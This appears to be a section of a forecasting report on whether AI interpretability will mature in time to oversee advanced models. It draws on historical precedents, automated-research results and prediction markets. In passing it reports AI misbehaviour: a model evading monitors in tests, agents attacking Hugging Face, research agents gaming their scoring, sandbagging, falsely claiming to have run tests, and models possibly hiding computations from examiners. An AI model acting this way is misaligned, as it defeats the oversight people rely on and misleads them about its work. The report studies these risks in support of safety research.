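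### How much time a delay would buy

Companies and governments could postpone the second and third deadlines by slowing development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

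The training delay matters for a company's place in that race, but it hardly moves the deadlines. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so much of the progress happens anyway. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would postpone the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and AI that beats experts at nearly everything by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait, which would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up. These estimates all come from the group's own model and are very uncertain.

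Medical treatments that held up in later research typically took 17 years to go from first description to a prominent study. The shortest interval among the historical cases was the three years between detecting Down syndrome by sequencing and selling the test. That is about seven times as long as a five-month delay, so a pause that short can't give interpretability the time that earlier methods needed.

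A five-month delay could still help with a specific job. Building and running a test with 300 varied flaws might take a year or two, and five months is between a fifth and two-fifths of that time. A delay is therefore much more useful if a company has already decided which measurement it will finish in the extra time.

A delay of years would almost certainly require an agreement with China. Amodei says that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which is less than the one-to-two-year lead he hoped for in 2025. He opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and would pause research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate a deal. Lifland may be right about the time needed, but plans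 for oversight can't rely on such a deal because none exists.

Slowing down future models can't delay the first deadline, because Astra is already in use. But developers can postpone further decline by choosing designs that keep important reasoning in text. AISI recommends deliberately preserving existing kinds of oversight and tracking whether they get worse. Many developers don't routinely measure the relevant properties, so they might not notice the loss otherwise.

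### Can oversight manage without it?

A company may not need to know what a model is thinking if it can stop the model from doing harm. It can limit what the model can access, watch what it does, block or reverse suspicious actions, and let people stop it. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, and at first it restricted the model's use inside the company. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the industry's best safety practices woefully inadequate but still accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

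These methods are also easier to test than interpretability. To measure how often a monitor misses sabotage, researchers can instruct a model to attempt it and count how many attempts go undetected. They know which actions are sabotage because they asked for them. They can't test in the same way whether interpretability detects a hidden aim that a model acquired by accident, because they can't produce such an aim by instruction.

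But OpenAI's own measurements of this kind also give reason not to rely on monitors alone. Astra got past the monitors in some tests, and OpenAI concluded that it needed ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. In a later clarification, it also warned that not observing failures doesn't show that a model is reliable across settings. Hubinger gave a similar warning about audits at Anthropic.

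The amount of material to review is also becoming a problem. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, there was so much evidence that outside investigators had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents", Axios reports. An AI monitor can read far more than a person, but the monitor also needs oversight.

Experts interviewed for AISI's report disagreed about whether watching and controlling a model's actions will be enough. It probably depends on what work the model is doing. A monitor can recognise a break-in from the actions alone, but an experiment that makes a safety method look better than it is can resemble an honest mistake. To catch it, the monitor would have to judge the quality of the research, and METR found models weakest at judgment. Restrictions also hinder the work more as a company hands more of it over to a model, because a model that runs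 the company's research needs access to its code, computers and data.

None of this proves that interpretability can fill the gap. Monitoring and restrictions may be enough for years for a coding assistant in a sealed environment. They are much less likely to be enough for a model that designs its successor, and such a model could exist as early as 2027.

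## From the precedents to a forecast

The precedents suggest that, after a method is first demonstrated, people take about 25 years to measure its errors and accept it for a consequential purpose. Counting from 2020, interpretability would reach that stage in about 2045, far too late to help oversee an AI that designs its successor in 2027. Whether it could get there much sooner depends mostly on how much of the research AI can do. It may also never become good enough for assurance.

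### Ten methods on one scale

The table lists the dates from the earlier cases. Brackets show an earlier event that could also count as the start, such as the first X-ray pattern from a protein. The last column gives the number of years until a method had reached both step 3 (measured errors) and step 4 (acceptance), in either order.

| Method and purpose | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Years to step 4 | Years to steps 3 and 4 |
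|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein crystallography for drug design | 1958 (1934) | By 1990 | 1992 | 1995 | 37 (61) | 37 (61) |
| MRI of anatomy | 1973 (1946) | 1980 | 1990 | 1984 | 11 (38) | 17 (44) |
| fMRI before brain surgery | 1992 (1990) | Mid-1990s | 2016 | 2007 | 15 (17) | 24 (26) |
| DNA sequencing in clinics | 1977 | 1980s | 1998 | 2013 | 36 | 36 |
| Explaining single-gene diseases | 1989 | 1990s | 2015 | 2013 | 24 | 26 |
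| Prenatal test for Down syndrome | 2008 (1997) | By 2011 | 2012 | 2011 | 3 (14) | 4 (15) |
| fMRI lie detection | 2001 | Partly | Not reached | Not reached | Over 25 | Over 25 |
| Diagnosing depression from genes | 1990s | Mid-2010s | Not reached | Not reached | About 30 so far | About 30 so far |
| Duke cancer signatures | 2006 (claimed) | Never | Never | 2007, later withdrawn | 1 | Never |
| Polygraph | Early 1900s | Unclear | Not reached | By the 1960s | Unclear | Over 100 |

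Some of these dates are rough. The 2016 test of fMRI covered group studies, not maps for surgeons. Clinics were sequencing DNA before 2013, so 36 years is an upper limit for sequencing. The table omits simple crystals because no single event marks their acceptance.

The Duke signatures show why acceptance alone is a poor measure of maturity. They did not work, yet they went from publication to clinical trials in a year, faster than any other method in the table.

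| Cases | Start | Finish | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six successes | Later | Step 4 alone | 19.5 years |
| Six successes | Later | Steps 3 and 4 | 25 years |
| Six successes | Earlier | Step 4 alone | 30 years |
| Six successes | Earlier | Steps 3 and 4 | 31 years |
| All ten | Later | Steps 3 and 4 | 28 to 36.5 years |

The last row is a range because two of the unfinished methods, fMRI lie detection and the genetic diagnosis of depression, are still fairly young. The median would be 28 years if both matured tomorrow and 36.5 years if neither ever did.

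The six successes took anywhere from 4 to 37 years, so their 25-year median is a weak guide to how long one new method will take, even though leaving out any one success moves the median only to 24 or 26.

### What interpretability has that the older methods lacked

Interpretability researchers can record every activation, copy the model, and repeat an experiment with one number changed. Their experiments are also cheap, while an hour of brain imaging with one volunteer costs about $1,000. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) let AI agents submit up to 64 texts at a time and see which of a sparse autoencoder's 131,072 features responded.

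*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that progress is also fairly easy to measure. For example, researchers can write an explanation of when a feature activates, use it to predict the feature's activations, and replace the real activations in the model with the predicted ones. If the explanation is good, the model should behave much as before.

Researchers can find a tool's faults quickly too. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and Anthropic dates its work on them to December 2025. By May 2026, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) had tested whether an oracle's confidence predicts its accuracy, using forty models that each had a secret word. For one type of model, the oracle's numerical confidence was higher on average when its answer was wrong. Scoring a few fixed confidence labels worked better.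 In July, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reported that training an oracle on models with a hidden concept could give it a blind spot for that concept.

These studies found serious problems within about seven months, whereas researchers didn't run a large test of fMRI's error rate until 24 years after its first human studies.

The field is growing as well. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth, and projects that the number could reach 300 to 500 a year by 2027. This growth should help, but it is weak evidence about reliability. The annual number of papers mentioning fMRI grew more than thirtyfold before the large test that exposed its faulty statistics.

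### What the older methods had that interpretability lacks

Because AI companies replace their models every few months, researchers may have to retrain a tool and measure its errors again for each new model. Barez and colleagues report that training one such tool, a kind of transcoder, can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips for a model with 9 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards.

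It is hard to establish the correct explanation of even a tiny network. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to explain networks that had learned group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team published an explanation in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. If specialists needed three attempts to explain a network built for study, a first explanation of a commercial model deserves little trust.

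The most serious difference is that a capable model, unlike a protein, may respond to being examined by misleading the examiner. Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn to spread a computation over many components or hide information among unrelated representations, especially if it could read about the methods used to examine it. They think this could lead to an arms race with no clear end. The closest precedent in the table is the polygraph, whose subjects can practise beating it and whose error rate is still unmeasured after a century.

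### AI agents as researchers

AI could outweigh all of these differences if it did most of the research. The most striking demonstration so far comes from a neighbouring problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak teacher stands in for people overseeing AI that is more capable than they are. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered:

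PGR = (strong model's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the best possible score is 80%, and the strong model reaches 75% with the teacher's help, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in a further five days, for about $18,000. One of the agents' ideas drew on interpretability. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that this idea used a probe to look for a direction in the strong model's activations that separated true from false, and that it scored 0.93.

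The gains were smaller elsewhere. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on maths problems but 0.47 on coding, and their second-best method made coding results worse. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the half-point improvement was within the noise. Anthropic suspects that a better trial would have shown a larger improvement, since it tested only one idea in a simple way.

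The agents also cheated. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often the agents could submit work for scoring prevented such tricks only when the limit was as low as around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

Agents do less well at interpretability itself. Tan and colleagues gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filings, and asked them to find the feature that best represented each. They compared the agents' choices with features experts had selected.

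| Measure | Best agent | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the feature responds, relative to the experts' choice | 75.4 | 100 |
| How well it separates the concept from similar text | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| How far strengthening it moves the model's output towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Average of the three for a single agent | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding a feature that goes with a concept, but much worse at finding one that changes what the model does. This comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because some of the expert features came from a public set of presets for steering models. Tan and colleagues also found that the agents often misread their own measurements. However, agents based on generally more capable models tended to score higher, so newer models will probably do better without any special effort.

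An agent can also seem more capable than it is. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to explain the components of six circuits that human researchers had already explained, and its answers seemed competitive with theirs. But the model behind the agent showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses, and it could guess others from superficial clues.

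The published explanations were not always a reliable standard for comparison either. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 new examples, they found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

### The work that stays slow

Even very fast AI speeds up a field only as far as the remaining human work allows. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

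k = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 70% of the work ten times as fast, k is about 2.7. If it does that 70% a hundred times as fast, k rises only to about 3.3. For k to reach 10, AI has to take over more than 90% of the work.

Much of the remaining work is checking. Anthropic thinks the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from the supply of ideas to evaluation. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan calls interpretability a "dream problem" for automated research. But he warns that automation won't advance the field unless some of the evaluation is automated too, and that nobody yet has the tools to evaluate the evaluators. He mentions agents that claimed to have tested the effect of removing components when their code showed they hadn't.

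Tan's group has built a partial remedy, an AI evaluator that examines a study's code and data as well as its text (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026, *The Story is Not the Science*). It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. This is progress, but agreement with human judges doesn't reveal mistakes that they and the evaluator share.

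*Prospects for Alignment Automation* predicts that AI will make progress on interpretability because software can verify some of the results, but warns that this progress may help only with well-specified safety problems. Those include detecting a planted flaw, where the answer is either right or wrong, but not deciding whether the planted flaws resemble natural ones.

Human checking is also slow. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random share of automatic explanations, for example 5%. For a model with 30 million features, that is 1.5 million explanations. At one minute each, the review would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. Reviewing a few thousand explanations would be enough to estimate the error rate, but probably not to find one rare, dangerous feature with a harmless label.

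The agents themselves may be untrustworthy. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that models could deliberately do poor work in machine-learning experiments without simple AI monitors noticing. Faster research also wouldn't shorten some other delays. A company may have to wait months for problems to appear in use before it learns whether a clean result was right, and outsiders can't confirm its tools until it gives them access.

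Mathematics might remove part of the bottleneck. To show with 95% confidence that a model causes a catastrophe in fewer than one in 10 million conversations, ordinary testing requires about 30 million conversations without one. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the Alignment Research Center's attempt to estimate how often such rare failures happen from the model's weights, without waiting for one to occur. The centre has an algorithm that estimates the average output of certain simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does.

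A trained commercial model is much harder. The researchers still need ways to identify the structure that training adds, describe the inputs the model receives in real use, and define good behaviour mathematically. Winer says the work on estimators can easily be done in parallel, which should suit AI agents. If the work succeeds, it could make assurance possible without hundreds of planted flaws, but it is at an early stage.

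### The chance of maturing in time

A simple formula combines the precedents with the speed-up. Let F(x) be the chance that a method matures within x years of its first demonstration. Interpretability is a years old and hasn't matured, so only durations longer than a are still possible. If t calendar years remain and research goes k times as fast as before, those years are worth kt ordinary ones. The chance of maturing in time is then

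P = [F(a + kt) − F(a)] / [1 − F(a)]

A lognormal distribution is a convenient choice for F. The logarithms of the durations then follow a bell curve, so a few methods take much longer than the rest. With a median of 25 years and a log standard deviation of 0.6, about two-thirds of methods take between 14 and 46 years.

Suppose that interpretability is six years old, two years remain, and k is 3. Then a + kt is 12, F(12) is 0.111 and F(6) is 0.009, so

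P = (0.111 − 0.009) / (1 − 0.009) ≈ 0.10

The chance is about 2% if AI doesn't speed up research at all, and 52% if it speeds it up tenfold. These inputs are illustrative, and the ten cases suggest two changes. The durations of the six successes vary more, with a log standard deviation of about 0.8. Some methods also never mature. If q is the share that never do, the formula becomes

P = (1 − q)[F(a + kt) − F(a)] / [1 − (1 − q)F(a)]

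Four of the ten methods have not matured, which suggests a q of 0.4. This counts fMRI lie detection and the genetic diagnosis of depression as failures, although they might still succeed.

| Assumptions, with two years left | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log standard deviation 0.6, no failures | 2% | 10% | 52% |
| Log standard deviation 0.8, no failures | 4% | 15% | 50% |
| Log standard deviation 0.8, 40% never mature | 2% | 9% | 30% |

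The speed-up matters far more than the other inputs. Using earlier start dates makes little difference, as long as they are used for both interpretability and the older methods. With the earlier dates, the median is 31 years, the log standard deviation is about 0.5, and interpretability, counted from 2014, is 12 years old. If k is 3 and 40% of methods never mature, the chance that interpretability matures by the end of 2030 is then 17%, compared with 19% with the later dates.

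### Separate forecasts for finding and assurance

A forecast needs events that someone could later check. Interpretability will have matured for finding flaws when investigators in a blind test on commercial models confirm clearly more flaws with interpretability tools than without them, and at least two companies routinely use such tools before release. It will have matured for assurance when researchers have measured a tool's rates of misses and false alarms on at least 300 varied flaws, independent groups have confirmed those rates, and a company or regulator treats a clean result as one of its grounds for allowing a release.

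The forecast for assurance uses the inputs in the last row of the table above. For finding use, acceptance alone is a fairer endpoint, because investigators confirm each finding by other means and a false alarm mostly just wastes their time. The six successes took a median of about 20 years to reach acceptance, with a log standard deviation of about 0.95. A reasonable allowance for failure is 20%, the share of unfinished fields in Snodin and Kinniment's sample of technologies.

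| Deadline | Finding, k = 1 | Finding, k = 3 | Finding, k = 10 | Assurance, k = 1 | Assurance, k = 3 | Assurance, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3% | 9% | 27% | 1% | 4% | 15% |
| End of 2030 | 11% | 31% | 62% | 5% | 19% | 45% |
| End of 2035 | 24% | 52% | 74% | 14% | 37% | 56% |
| End of 2050 | 49% | 72% | 78% | 34% | 54% | 59% |

The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms professionals. The table has no row for September 2026, when written reasoning began to lose its value, because neither use had matured by then.

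A threefold speed-up is a reasonable central guess for the next few years. It is at the top of METR's range for Anthropic's overall research in October, but AI is improving quickly. The 15% for assurance by the end of 2027 is too high. An AI that made research ten times as fast would be close to the superhuman researcher that people wanted to check with interpretability tools.

The speed-up will probably also change over time. If k were 3 in 2027 and 10 in each of the next three years, interpretability would make 33 ordinary years' worth of progress by the end of 2030, and the chance for assurance would be 41%. Much of that progress would come from AI that nobody could yet check in this way.

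Readers who are unsure about the deadline can average the rows. Someone who thinks the end of 2027 and the end of 2050 are equally likely would get 29% for assurance at k = 3, the average of 4% and 54%.

Evidence about interpretability itself justifies some adjustment to these figures. The figures for finding use look low, because Anthropic already uses the tools in its audits and natural language autoencoders have helped agents in one auditing game. No test has yet shown a clear benefit on commercial models, but somebody could run one that does within a year.

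However, *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) found no benefit on a related task. It tested whether three interpretability tools helped an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 predict another model's behaviour, using the same accuracy score as for the Duke signatures. Across all settings, the tools changed the agent's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. Giving the agent every description of a short transcript at once did not help either.

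About 45% seems reasonable for finding use by the end of 2030. For assurance, there is less reason to depart from the table's 19%. Researchers could build a large test in a year or two, which supports a higher figure, but natural flaws may differ from planted ones, and capable models may learn to evade the tools.

### Amodei's bet and Nanda's hopes

Amodei bets strongly on an "MRI for AI" by April 2035. If betting strongly means a chance of at least 80%, his estimate is far higher than the table's, which is 37% for assurance use by the end of 2035 at a k of 3. Even a k of 10 gives only 56%, because the model assumes a 40% chance that a method never matures. Reaching 85% requires assuming both a tenfold speed-up and only a 10% chance of failure. The disagreement is therefore as much about whether assurance is possible as about how fast research will go.

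Kahneman and Tversky's correction offers another way to take Amodei's view into account. The middle of his range is late 2032, when interpretability will be nearly 13 years old. If the correlation between such predictions and outcomes is 0.3, which is only a guess, the corrected estimate is

25 + 0.3 × (13 − 25) = 21.4 years

This raises the chance of assurance by the end of 2035 from 37% to 40%.

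Anthropic's nearer goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. "Most" could mean little more than half, which would help greatly in finding problems, but a clean result would be only weak evidence that a model has none. The use of interpretability to find problems has only a 9% chance of maturing by the end of 2027 at a k of 3, or perhaps 15% to 20% after an adjustment like the one for 2030.

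Neel Nanda's more modest hopes fit the forecast better. In the summary of their July 2025 interview, Wiblin writes that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should help people muddle through alongside other techniques. If a flaw depended on a single concept, tools that good would detect it about 81% of the time. With the earlier assumption of 5% false alarms, a clean result would lower the risk from 10% to about 2.2%, but a company would still need other grounds for releasing a dangerous model.

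People who sell interpretability tend to be more confident. Eric Ho, a founder of Goodfire, predicts that researchers will fully decode neural networks by 2028, according to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. That goal is more demanding than assurance, which has a 9% chance of being achieved by the end of 2028 under the table's assumptions with k = 3. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire is also confident that researchers can build the necessary tools before companies widely deploy superintelligent models.

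### What prediction markets have asked

Prediction markets offer some outside opinions, but their questions differ from the ones that matter for oversight. Manifold, where people bet with play money, hosts several of these markets. Their prices change constantly, and some have only a few traders.

The busiest market is about scientific novelty. Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern* has 789 traders and a probability of 26%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, will resolve it using his own judgment. For a yes, someone must have found a pattern or representation inside a language model whose meaning "wasn't familiar to AI and cognitive science in 2006". Finding where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower doesn't count, because programmers could already represent such facts by then. A tool could therefore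 detect deception without meeting the terms, since people understood deception long before 2006.

Another market tracked progress on 200 research problems that Nanda listed in December 2022. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) resolved at 14%, or about 28 problems, up from 12 problems when the market opened in July 2023. Despite its title, the market counted any problem that the list showed as having work from before 2025, so 14% may overstate how many were solved.

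Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* is closer to the ambitious programme. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, counts as solved when researchers generally accept that they understand most of its internal computations well enough to explain and predict its behaviour reliably from its components. The price was 33%, with only eight traders and a closing date in 2055. Since the question is about a percentage, the price probably reflects how much of the model traders expect to be understood.

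Manifold's *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get* is a market on the most that any one company will earn from mechanistic interpretability in 2028, in 2022 dollars. It resolves according to the market creator's best estimate in January 2030. Sixteen traders gave a 64% chance of at least $10 million and a 30% chance of at least $100 million. Revenue would show demand for the tools but not that they work, since unreliable tools such as the polygraph have also had many customers.

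How urgently oversight will need interpretability depends partly on whether people can follow models' reasoning. Traders on Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* put a 70% chance on a leading model with millions of users reasoning in a form people can't follow by the end of 2030. The market is thin, with 22 traders, but 70% is well above the 45% chance that the finding use will be mature by the same date, and more than three times the chance for assurance.
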